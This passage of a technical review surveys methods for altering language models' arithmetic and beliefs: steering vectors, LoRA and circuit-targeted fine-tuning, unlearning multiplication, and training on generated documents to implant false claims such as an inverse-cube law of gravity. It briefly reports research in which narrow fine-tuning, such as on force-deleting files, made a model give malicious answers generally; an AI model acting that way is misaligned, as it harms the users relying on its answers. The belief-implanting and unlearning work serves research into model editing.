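Suppose singular subjects lie at +1 along $b$ and plural subjects at −1. Setting $\beta = 1$ moves both to 0, which erases the distinction between them. Setting $\beta = 2$ reflects them, so they swap positions. Subtracting the fixed vector $2b$ would also turn singular subjects into plural ones, but it would move plural subjects to −3, where they are still plural. Reversing agreement in both directions therefore requires a reflection.

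Hao and Linzen tested BERT on sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy", with the main verb hidden. BERT preferred the right verb 91.7% of the time before the intervention. After they changed its activations along eight directions at every token in layer 8, with $\beta = 5$, it preferred the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. This $\beta$ moves a subject from +1 to −4, well past its mirror image at −1. Smaller values had smaller effects in the same direction. The effect at $\beta = 5$ is far stronger than the one Niu and colleagues achieved by silencing a single number neuron in the same model, though they studied determiners instead of verbs.

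Where the intervention worked depended on the sentence. If only the subject showed whether it was singular or plural, changing the activation at the subject in the early layers switched nearly all the verbs between singular and plural. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular, and changing the activation at the subject alone had no effect. Changing the activations at both the subject and "admires" also failed, because by the middle layers BERT had spread the information to other tokens as well.

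The edit had little effect on fluency. Applying the same change to words other than nouns and verbs did not affect how well BERT predicted them, whereas changing eight random directions raised perplexity 53-fold on average. In the early layers, editing the subject changes a verb elsewhere in the sentence, which suggests that BERT still applies its usual agreement rule but to the opposite number. The researchers tested only "is" and "are". A more complete test would check whether the model also changes "himself" to "themselves".

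Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, propose a different matrix for steering. They collect the activations from examples of a task and compute $R$, which records how strongly the activations extend in each direction. The conceptor is

$C = R\,(R + cI)^{-1}$

and the steered activation is $h' = \gamma C h$, where the researcher chooses the constants $c$ and $\gamma$. The matrix keeps most of the activation in directions that the task's examples use heavily and shrinks it in the others. The table compares its accuracy on GPT-J with that of an added vector, for the best settings of each. In the middle column, the researchers first centred the vector by subtracting a general average.

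| Task | Added vector | Centred vector | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| Word to antonym | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Lower case to capitalised | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |

Conceptors did better on every task, though Postmus and Abreu did not measure how conceptors affect GPT-J's other abilities. All the tasks involve selecting something GPT-J can already do. A conceptor would not help with adding one, because it can only stretch or shrink an activation along fixed perpendicular directions. For the ten digits on the circle, $R$ is the same in every direction, so the conceptor makes the circle smaller or larger and leaves each digit at its original angle. It cannot reverse grammatical number either, since that requires multiplying a direction by a negative number.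 Changing an operation would require fitting a matrix to pairs of activations from before and after the operation.

### Adding one after seeing examples

Language models can learn from a prompt alone to add one to the answer of every sum. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave six models examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by a new sum. All six often answered one more than the true total, and the best did so almost every time after eight examples, on numbers up to 999. The researchers produced this change with prompts rather than a steering vector, then traced it to particular attention heads, whose outputs they could remove or add.

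Most of this work used Gemma 2 9B and single-digit numbers. Given 16 examples, the model followed the new rule in 86% of cases. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six heads in the later layers with those from a prompt that contained ordinary sums, and the model gave the ordinary total every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

Ye and colleagues think the model still computes the ordinary sum in its earlier layers. When it processes the unexpected 3 after "1 + 1 =", one group of heads records the mismatch. At the last equals sign, the six heads attend to the answers in the examples, pick up the recorded mismatch and add the "plus one" step. Their circuit doesn't account for the whole behaviour, but the experiment with the six heads supports the idea that the extra step is separate from the addition.

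They also added the heads' outputs to prompts with no addition in them, such as "2=2" followed by "3=", and included three more heads with weaker effects. Each head had a different effect. For example, one raised the score of the next digit up, another raised the scores of all larger digits, and a third lowered the score of the original digit. Together, the nine heads favoured 4 after "3=" and the corresponding answer for other digits. The published results are changes in scores, so they do not show how often steering succeeded.

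Adding the same vector for every digit can raise every sum by one only if later layers turn that vector into a different change for each digit. The rotation example excludes this only because it assumes that later layers map each activation to the nearest digit. Without that assumption, a fixed vector could be enough, provided the editor adds it where the model already has components that can use it to add one. The model would then be combining two operations it already had, which makes this a weaker case of creating an operation than it first appears.

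The same heads also helped with adding two, shifting letters along the alphabet and choosing the option after the right one in multiple-choice questions. They helped much less with base-8 addition, where the required change to the ordinary answer depends on the digits. In base 8, 60 + 16 is 76, as usual, but 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41, and 13 + 35 is 50 instead of 48. Gemma answered correctly in 93 of 100 cases where the ordinary answer was also right in base 8, but in only 14 of 100 where just the last digit had to change and 16 of 100 where both digits did.

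A rule that raises a sum only when the numbers being added end in 7 and 8 has the same kind of condition, so the editor would have to make the "plus one" signal depend on both unit digits.

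## Fine-tuning selected parts of a model on a changed procedure

A condition such as "only when the units digits are 7 and 8" is hard to build into a steering vector but easy to express in training examples. A researcher could write a few thousand sums, add one to the answer wherever the units digits are 7 and 8, leave the other answers correct to mark the edit's scope, and train the model on the whole set.

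ROME and MEMIT calculate their weight changes from a formula, at places that the researcher chooses in advance. Fine-tuning instead measures the model's error on the examples and repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it:

$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \displaystyle\sum_{(x,y)} \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the sum runs over prompts $x$ and their required answers $y$. The formula constrains only the answers. Many settings of the weights can give the same answers, and training stops at whichever it reaches first. For the units-digit rule, training might change how the model combines 7 and 8, leave addition unchanged and add a correction in a late layer, or memorise the altered sums.

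Full fine-tuning trains every weight, so it could arrive at any of these solutions. Researchers can narrow the options by limiting the form of the update or training only some of the model's components.

### LoRA as a sum of rank-one edits

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$W' = W + \dfrac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. A $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

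Let $b_i$ be the columns of $B$ and $a_i$ the rows of $A$. An input $x$ then receives the extra output

$\dfrac{\alpha}{r}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i \cdot x)$

Each term has the same form as a ROME edit, but ROME adds only one term to a single matrix, whereas LoRA usually adds $r$ terms to each of many matrices and fits them all to the examples together. If GPT-J represents answers as a helix, raising every sum by one takes eight output directions, so rank 8 in one suitable matrix would be just enough. However, the training objective doesn't favour that solution over a less general one. Applying LoRA to a single example, as in the baseline for logic edits, also gives up the main advantage of training, which is using many examples to define an edit's scope.

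### Training the heads that fetch the numbers

The simplest way to restrict fine-tuning is to find the components that matter for arithmetic and train only those. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, did this with the attention heads of Llama 2. They compared prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions without a calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to", and patched one component at a time. Fewer than 5% of the heads markedly affected the answer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, most of these were in layers 12 to 17. Some attended mainly to the numbers and others to the operator. Later MLP layers produced the answer, as in the other models whose circuits researchers have traced.

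They then trained 32 of the model's 1,024 heads on four collections of mathematics problems and froze everything else. The table compares the result with full fine-tuning on the same data. The last two columns show results on general tests of knowledge and question answering.

| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | AddSub | SingleEq | SVAMP | MMLU | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.6% | 30.5% | 65.4% | 34.7% | 46.0% | 59.8% |
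| All weights trained | 24.6% | 53.7% | 68.2% | 50.3% | 40.5% | 54.0% |
| 32 heads trained | 27.4% | 50.6% | 69.7% | 55.8% | 46.4% | 59.6% |

Training 32 heads improved mathematics about as much as training all the weights, and it avoided the drop of more than 5 points on each general test that training all the weights caused. The 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Training on correct mathematics can therefore harm other abilities when it updates every weight.

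These gains are probably weak evidence about how the model adds. Training the heads changes the input to the later MLP layers but not how those layers process it. The test problems are mostly word problems, so the model may have become better at finding the right numbers and choosing the right operation. When the researchers also trained three MLP layers, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 27.4% to 28.0%, and MMLU fell by 1.2 points. An editor could perhaps use the same heads to make a model subtract when the input contains "plus", but a new rule for 7 + 8 would probably require changes in the MLP layers.

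*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) also found that a few heads matter far more than the rest. Disabling one head in layer 17 of Llama-7B cut accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%, whereas 976 of the 1,024 heads each changed accuracy across the four operations by 2% or less. Disabling a head in layer 14 hardly affected addition but reduced average accuracy on all four operations from 74.8% to 62.7%. The paper also reports that LoRA training on two-digit arithmetic amplifies neurons that the original model already uses, so training towards correct answers seems to strengthen the existing procedure. Training towards different answers could not succeed that way, because strengthening the neurons that promote the original answer, such as 95, makes a new answer, such as 96, less likely.

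### Giving more capacity to the layers that change

Comparing training 32 chosen heads with training the whole model doesn't show whether the choice of heads matters, because training any 1% of the weights might protect general ability. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) included a random control in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, though for layers instead of heads. They chose five mathematical tasks on which their models did badly before training, and set aside 20% of the problems for testing.

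Their method, CircuitLoRA, needs two rounds of training. The first is an ordinary fine-tuning run. The researchers find the task's circuit before and after this run by scoring the connections between components, then pick the five layers whose connections changed most. In the second round, they start again from the original model and give those layers a LoRA rank of 32 and the others a rank of 8. The control uses the same ranks, but with five randomly chosen layers at rank 32.

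| Training | Share of weights trained | Sums and differences up to 300 | Multiplication and division | Number sequences | Least common multiple | Linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.3% | 39.8% | 15.7% | 18.8% | 32.0% |
| All weights | 100% | 79.2% | 95.8% | 91.5% | 91.4% | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 0.11% | 72.6% | 90.0% | 67.1% | 86.4% | 84.1% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 80.5% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 98.6% |
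| Five random layers | 0.72% | 77.5% | 95.5% | 81.7% | 90.4% | 97.7% |
| CircuitLoRA | 0.72% | 82.7% | 96.0% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 99.4% |

The choice of layers made a clear difference for number sequences (10.5 points) and for sums and differences (5.2 points), but almost none for multiplication and division. A rank-2 update alone raised accuracy on sums and differences from 18.3% to 72.6%. Such a small update is unlikely to contain a complete method of adding three-digit numbers, so the original model probably already had most of what it needed. The model is also unlikely to have merely memorised the training answers, because the test problems were new.

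Wang and colleagues found that connections changed two to three times as much as components during training. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires a circuit instead of adding parts to it. But the difference may come partly from how change was measured. If a component counts as part of the circuit for as long as any of its connections does, the set of components will always look more stable than the set of connections. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, and the early layers barely changed.

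They also trained the model on two-step problems such as "(61 − 45) × 45 =". Accuracy rose from 0.9% to 64.7% with LoRA at rank 32 and to 67.2% with CircuitLoRA. CircuitLoRA still reached 65.5% when the researchers chose the layers from the circuits for the two separate steps instead of the circuit for the combined task. In this experiment, the model was trained and tested on the same kind of problem. Training it on only one step and then testing it on two-step problems would be more useful to someone editing a model, because it would show whether the rest of the model uses what the training changed.

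### Removing multiplication while keeping addition

All of these experiments trained models to give correct answers, so the old and new procedures did not conflict. Unlearning research creates such a conflict by training a model to lose an ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model from scratch on English text and all four arithmetic operations, presented as equations and word problems. They then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

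They compared three methods. Gradient difference raises the model's error on multiplication and division and lowers it on addition and subtraction:

$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$

The second method, maximum entropy, replaces the first term with one that pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on the unwanted problems. The third, representation misdirection, pushes the activations for those problems in a random direction. The table gives accuracy at a learning rate that worked reasonably well for each method.

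| Method | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| Gradient difference | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| Representation misdirection | 61.5% | 6.8% |

By these scores, the first two methods removed the operations but lowered other scores by 6 to 8 points. The learning rate had to be set precisely. With gradient difference, a rate of 0.000007 left multiplication and division at 83.3%, while 0.000008 reduced them to 1.5%. At 0.00002, addition and subtraction also fell, to 18.3%.

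The first two methods took only ten training steps, whereas the model had learned arithmetic over 1,000. Such a quick change could easily block an ability without removing it, so Lee and colleagues tested this by retraining the models on multiplication and division for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best score among them at each point. For comparison, they used an "oracle", a model trained from scratch without multiplication or division. The oracle is a better baseline than a blank network because it can already read numbers and add, which should help it learn to multiply. The unlearned models recovered the operations much faster than the oracle learned them.

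Another experiment separated behaviour from ability more directly. The researchers trained the original model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on all kinds of problems until the two matched almost perfectly, and trained a randomly initialised network to copy the oracle too. All three models now behaved alike. When the researchers taught them multiplication and division, the original model, which had once known these operations, learned them much faster than the other two, so its weights still held something that no longer showed in its answers.

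Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network removed much of this advantage, because the new network had learned only from the answers. The researchers also tried a cheaper version, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by the same kind of copying:

$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets the extent of the damage. For arithmetic, relearning slowed noticeably only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55, which shrinks every original weight to 45% of its value or less. At $\alpha = 0.6$, relearning took about 20% as much data as the original training.

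The small number ranges make the results weaker evidence about computation. The multiplications used whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives only 400 ordered pairs, and these appeared many times in training, so the model may have memorized the products. The held-out test questions could have new wording but still involve products that had appeared in training. Repeating the experiment with larger numbers, and keeping some pairs out of both the original training and the relearning, would show whether a general method of multiplying survives in the same way.

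Even so, the result matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model to answer 96 to 37 + 58, because getting the desired answers, even on a very large set of sums, does not show that the model has lost ordinary addition.

### Documents about a false law of gravity

Researchers can train a model on text about a world in which the altered rule holds, instead of on altered answers. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, including that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they began with a several-paragraph description of a world where it is true. A language model then expanded the description into 40,000 documents, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result with rank-64 LoRA.

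A long description can also specify consequences that a short edit leaves open, such as whether the new law changes the length of a year or some other mechanism keeps it the same.

The true law of gravity makes the force between two masses proportional to $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance between them, and the false law makes it proportional to $1/r^3$. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one. Slocum and colleagues report that the trained model used the inverse cube law when it solved physics problems. The false law also influenced its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, a question several steps removed from the law. But when the researchers showed the model a text based on the false law and asked what was wrong with it, the model could identify the law as the error.

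So the model could still use the true law, and which law it used depended on the type of question. As with formulas edited by MEMIT, the training may have changed only the formula the model recalls, replacing a 2 with a 3, and not its arithmetic. A separate language model also graded the answers by whether they fitted the false law better than the true one, which is a looser standard than requiring a correct number.

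A better test would ask about a consequence of the law that the model would normally recall rather than derive. Gravity keeps a planet in a circular orbit, so under the inverse cube law $v^2/r \propto 1/r^3$, where $v$ is the planet's speed and $r$ is its distance from the star. The speed is then proportional to $1/r$, and the time for one orbit, $2\pi r/v$, is proportional to $r^2$. Under the real law it is proportional to $r^{3/2}$. A planet four times as far from its star would therefore take 16 times as long to complete an orbit, rather than the 8 times that astronomy textbooks imply. If the training documents never mention orbital periods, a model that answers 16 must have derived the result from the new law.

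AlphaEdit did much worse overall than document training on the false claims. The researchers had to break each description into single sentences with a short subject and object. The model could not connect a sentence with the others if it left out the context, but if the sentence included the context, the key at the subject's last token also carried information about the preceding words. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve its results.

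The size of the update mattered less than how the model was trained. Rank-1 LoRA did much worse than rank 64 after one pass through the documents, but recovered after ten. Using a variety of documents mattered more for claims that contradict basic knowledge. For one such claim, the share of answers that fitted the claim fell from 80% to 50% when the model was trained on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of steps.

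Across the 24 claims, training worked better when the original model already gave the false answer a higher probability. This suggests that arithmetic would be hard to change, since a capable model probably gives a statement like "37 + 58 = 96" a very low probability. Documents that introduce a new operation with its own name and symbol would avoid contradicting ordinary addition, but would also leave it unchanged.

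### When the cheapest solution is a change of character

Training a model on false content can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Some of Slocum and colleagues' models brought up the implanted topic where it did not belong. One had learned false claims about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and could mention the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced the problem. So did starting every training document with a fixed marker, which taught the model to raise the topic mainly after that marker. Neither measure removed the effect completely.

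Research on persona vectors in 2025 found a more serious kind of spread, in which narrow fine-tuning changed a model's character. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, which researchers build from prompts that tell the model to show the trait and prompts that tell it to suppress the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts that researchers could use the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination to predict and control these changes. Adding such a vector made a model's answers misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the effect. In one illustration, a model fine-tuned only to delete files by force then gives malicious answers to general questions.

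The proposed explanation is that gradient descent moves the whole model along an existing "evil" direction because this reduces the training error faster than learning a narrow new behaviour. Training on false arithmetic could have a similar effect. If every sum in the training set is one too high, the model could learn the rule "every sum is one higher" or the rule "this assistant gives wrong answers". A model that learned the second rule might also give wrong capital cities or bad medical advice.

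If the training set also contains correct examples from outside the scope, such as ordinary multiplications and true facts, the shortcut of answering falsely in general raises the error on those examples. The framing of the false claims also matters. Slocum and colleagues trained one set of models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claims were true. Once they removed the instruction, the models no longer endorsed the claims. The researchers suggest that training had changed how the models played a role instead of how they ordinarily answered. When the documents were only labelled as false, with no instruction to pretend, the models still absorbed most of the claims, except those that contradicted basic knowledge.

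Tests of whether an arithmetic edit is local should cover factual questions and requests for advice as well as other sums. They could also compare the model's activations along known persona vectors before and after training.

### Telling a new procedure from a new response

Suppose a researcher trains a model to make every sum one too high. The training examples add two numbers below 100, written in symbols, and leave out 64 + 29. The model might learn to add differently, so that anything that uses the sum receives the higher value. It might calculate the usual sum and add one just before it answers. Or it might memorise the training answers. The table shows what the model would answer under each solution when it must reply with only a number.

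| Prompt | New addition | One added to the final answer | Memorised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 + 29 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| 412 + 357 | 770 | 770 | 769 |
| (64 + 29) × 2 | 188 | 187 | 186 |

Unseen numbers expose memorisation, but only the two-step problem can distinguish a late correction from a new procedure. The model has to solve it in a single reply without written working. If it writes out "64 + 29 = 94", it has already given one final answer and will carry the 94 into the next step under either solution. Tests that allow written working, as the published example for the geometric mean did, can therefore make a late correction look like a new procedure.

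The edited model can also be tested on the same arithmetic in other notations. A correction that depends on the plus sign or on the layout of the training prompts should fail on a word problem or a line of Python. If the training changed neurons that the model uses for all three forms, the new answer should appear in each. Failure on a word problem is hard to interpret, though, because the model may have taken the wrong numbers or the wrong operation from the story. The researcher should first check that the unedited model solves the same word problems.

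Relearning speed can show whether the edited model retains the old procedure. The researcher would retrain it on ordinary sums and do the same with a model that had learned only the altered rule from the start. If the edited model learned ordinary addition much faster, that would suggest the procedure was still in its weights. But the comparison model may also learn quickly, because the altered rule makes every sum one too high. The model probably has to work out the true sum before adding one, so it only needs to drop the last step.

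A rule that doesn't depend on the old answer would give a clearer result. For example, a researcher could redefine "×" to mean the larger number minus the smaller, so that the model can answer 1 for 6 × 7 without computing 42. If the model then recovers ordinary multiplication in a few training steps, while a model that has never multiplied needs hundreds, the old procedure was still intact and fine-tuning had only changed which procedure the symbol triggers.

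## Why edits miss related cases and damage other abilities

Suppose a researcher wants a model to make every sum one too high, and edits its answer to 37 + 58 from 95 to 96. Afterwards the model still gives 45 for 27 + 18, and it is worse at translating French. These two failures may have separate causes. There are five main explanations, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Failure it accounts for | Prediction |
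|---|---|---|
| Many components carry out addition, and the edit changes only some of them | missed sums | editing more of those components changes more sums |
| The edit overrides one answer and leaves addition intact | missed sums | the old answer returns when the prompt changes |
| One example does not specify which other sums should change | missed sums | the same method works once it has more examples |
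| The edited components also serve other tasks | damage | tasks that share those components suffer most |
| The editing method degrades the weights, whatever the target | damage | all abilities decline as edits accumulate |

The first two rows are easy to confuse because in both the model fails to give the new answer to 27 + 18. But an edit that changes part of the mechanism for addition should make some other sums go wrong in new ways, such as a changed units digit with an unchanged carry, whereas an edit that only overrides one answer should leave the other sums exactly as they were.

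### Does it matter where the edit goes?

An editor who knew which components store a fact would expect to get the best results by editing those components. In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers and then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers, one at a time. They scored each edit as

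$\dfrac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5. They put the tracing results on a similar scale, from 0 if restoring a layer's clean output recovered none of the true answer's probability to 1 if it recovered all of it.

For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but the edits still worked. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Layer choice explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

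ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Success varied little within most layers, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. However, they also found no useful connection between tracing results and editing success when they tried other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. They then made the editing task resemble tracing by having the editor restore the true answer when the subject was noisy. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

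Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit is evidence of where a model encodes a behaviour. They adapted methods for aligning whole models so that they could find the best possible edit at a given location. In an example where earlier edits had seemed to confirm a location, they found that the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. They concluded that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited components encode the behaviour.

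Changing the answer to 37 + 58 by editing layer 16 would not show that layer 16 computes the sum. Evidence that many components contribute to addition has to come from circuit studies, such as the one that found contributing neurons in 16 layers of Llama 3 8B.

Where an edit is made could still matter more for a procedure than for a fact. An editor can override a single answer from many places in the model, but an edit that also changes other sums probably has to act before the model finishes calculating. The edits to mathematical formulas hint at this, because moving the worked examples to middle layers helped models apply a new rule to other numbers, though the benefit may have come from keeping the edits apart. A researcher could repeat the GPT-J experiment with sums, editing at the equals sign in each layer, to test whether activation patching predicts how many other sums change as well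 as whether the edited one does.

### The old answer can come back

If an edit only overrides an answer, the original should reappear when something weakens the override. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* by adding text before the edited prompt. In one example, they edited Llama 3 8B Instruct to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name, but went back to Biden's when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

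The added text was a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question containing it. The table shows how often the old answer returned. Without the added text, all four methods had scored 100% on the edited prompts.

| Method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

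These rates are probably higher than for ordinary edits, because the researchers built the test set from cases in which they had seen an edit revert.

To find the cause, Xie and colleagues copied activations from the run with the added text into the run without it. At the last token of the subject, copying from the earlier layers made the new answer less likely. At the last token of the prompt, copying from the later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one. Some attention heads in those later layers promoted the old answer, while the MLP layers tended to suppress it. They conclude that these heads still hold the original knowledge. If so, the spread of a fact over many components helps explain the override, because the editor changed an MLP layer but left attention heads that can still produce the old answer.

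But all three kinds of text contain the old answer, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt. A researcher could distinguish the two possibilities by adding text about a third person. If the edited model then named that person as president, the heads would be copying. For a sum, the researcher could put "37 + 57 = 94" before "37 + 58 =". This text doesn't contain 95, so if the model went back to 95, it would have to be calculating the answer.

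Models that write out their reasoning can start with an edited answer and then replace it, even without any added text. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles. Its output began with "Dagobert?", then cast doubt on that answer and ended with Clovis I. The researchers treat this as a conflict with older knowledge, but the new answer was also wrong, since Eteocles is a son of Oedipus in Greek myth. Dagobert and Clovis were both Frankish kings, so the edit seems to have shifted the model's answers toward Frankish history without making it reliably produce Dagobert.

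A model would abandon an edited sum even more easily, because it can check 37 + 58 by adding 30 to 50 and 7 to 8, and neither step involves the edited prompt. The strongest evidence that an original procedure survives still comes from studies that trained models rather than editing their weights directly. Lee and colleagues trained models to fail at multiplication, and the models later relearned it unusually fast. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false law of gravity, and it could still identify that law as an error.

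### Giving the same statement in the prompt

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* argues that a single example often doesn't settle what else should change. This is certainly true of a sum like 37 + 58, but it may not be the main reason that weight edits miss related cases. A researcher can test this by putting the same example in the model's prompt instead of editing the weights. If the example is too vague, the model should miss the same cases with the prompt as with the edit.

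In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) used Selective Contextual Reasoning, which makes this comparison possible. The method stores each edit as text, retrieves the relevant one when a question arrives and adds it to the prompt. The table gives later results for single factual edits to Qwen3-14B from Ren and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier benchmark.

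| Method | Reliability | Generality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| ROME | 68.5% | 45.4% | 5.5% |
| Statement retrieved into the prompt | 49.3% | 58.4% | 34.7% |

ROME made the model give the requested answer more often, but the model rarely used that answer in further steps. With the statement in its prompt, the same model used it in further steps about six times as often. The statement therefore gave the model enough information to draw many conclusions that it missed after the weight edit. The model was also better at applying a new formula to numbers when the formula was in the prompt than when ROME or MEMIT had edited it into the weights.

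Even when the statement was in its prompt, the model missed about two thirds of the consequences. Some of these may have been ambiguous, and others too hard for the model.

ROME also scores much lower on reliability here than in earlier studies, where its scores were near-perfect. Many of those studies used teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens and checks only whether the model predicts the next one. Ren and colleagues let the models write freely and had another language model judge the answers. They checked 250 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 96%. Part of the apparent gap between changing a model's answer and getting the model to use the new answer may therefore come from tests that overstated how often the change succeeded.

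### Which weights arithmetic depends on

If arithmetic shares most of its weights with other abilities, changing how a model adds should harm those abilities too. Merullo and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, although they were studying memorisation. They deleted the directions in OLMo-2 7B's weights that mattered for few inputs, and performance fell much more on arithmetic than on logical reasoning.

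They ranked the directions by curvature, or how sharply the error rises along each one. Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so they used an approximation. For each weight matrix, they recorded the inputs and the error gradients at the output over about 20 million tokens of text. They then found the main directions $v_j$ among the inputs, with average strength $\mu_j$, and the main directions $u_i$ among the gradients, with average strength $\lambda_i$. This splits the matrix into parts,

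$W = \displaystyle\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$

and the part that reads from $v_j$ and writes to $u_i$ has a curvature of roughly $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The researchers kept the parts with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

The method depends on averaging curvature over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest, so its average is 0.01. Another direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1, so the method keeps it and deletes the specialised one.

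The damage affected some abilities much more than others. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, but the computer science score stayed at about 26%. When questions came with a source text, the model kept 93% to 99% of its accuracy, so it could still read and use facts that it could no longer recall. Recall fell most for rare facts. Accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78%, while accuracy on some of the most common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed.

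These results suggest that an edit confined to the specialised directions could change arithmetic without much harm to logic or reading. But arithmetic may also depend on the shared directions that the researchers kept, and editing those could harm many tasks. The experiment also doesn't separate arithmetic from factual recall, because the same deletion damaged both. And since even a specialised direction can serve many sums, an edit meant for one sum could break others, such as 27 + 18, even if it left the model's French intact.

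### Mathematics after factual edits

The remaining explanation is that the problem comes from the editing method rather than from what is being edited. The clearest test is to edit facts and then measure an unrelated ability. Ren and colleagues made 10 or 100 factual edits in sequence to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems and three general tests. Before editing, the model averaged 53.5% on mathematics and 54.2% on the general tests.

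| Method | Mathematics, 10 edits | Mathematics, 100 edits | General tests, 10 edits | General tests, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.7% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| RECT | 45.1% | 0.0% | 50.4% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 52.9% |

RECT is a version of ROME that limits how much the weights change, and MEND trains a second network to predict weight changes. The published results list the same figure for two different tests, so RECT's mathematics score after 10 edits may be too low.

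After 100 edits, three of the four methods had destroyed the models' mathematical ability, although none of the edits concerned mathematics. The models that scored zero on the general tests had probably stopped producing usable answers at all, rather than losing only their mathematical ability. Those tests include multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would earn some marks.

AlphaEdit is the important exception. It left mathematical ability almost unchanged, so editing weights does not inevitably damage other abilities. But its edits carried over poorly to related cases. After a sequence of edits to the same model, reliability was 46% and portability only 7.6%. A method can therefore largely preserve other abilities and still miss related cases, so the two failures need separate explanations. AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model. In the same study, its scores after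 sequential edits were close to zero on Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B.

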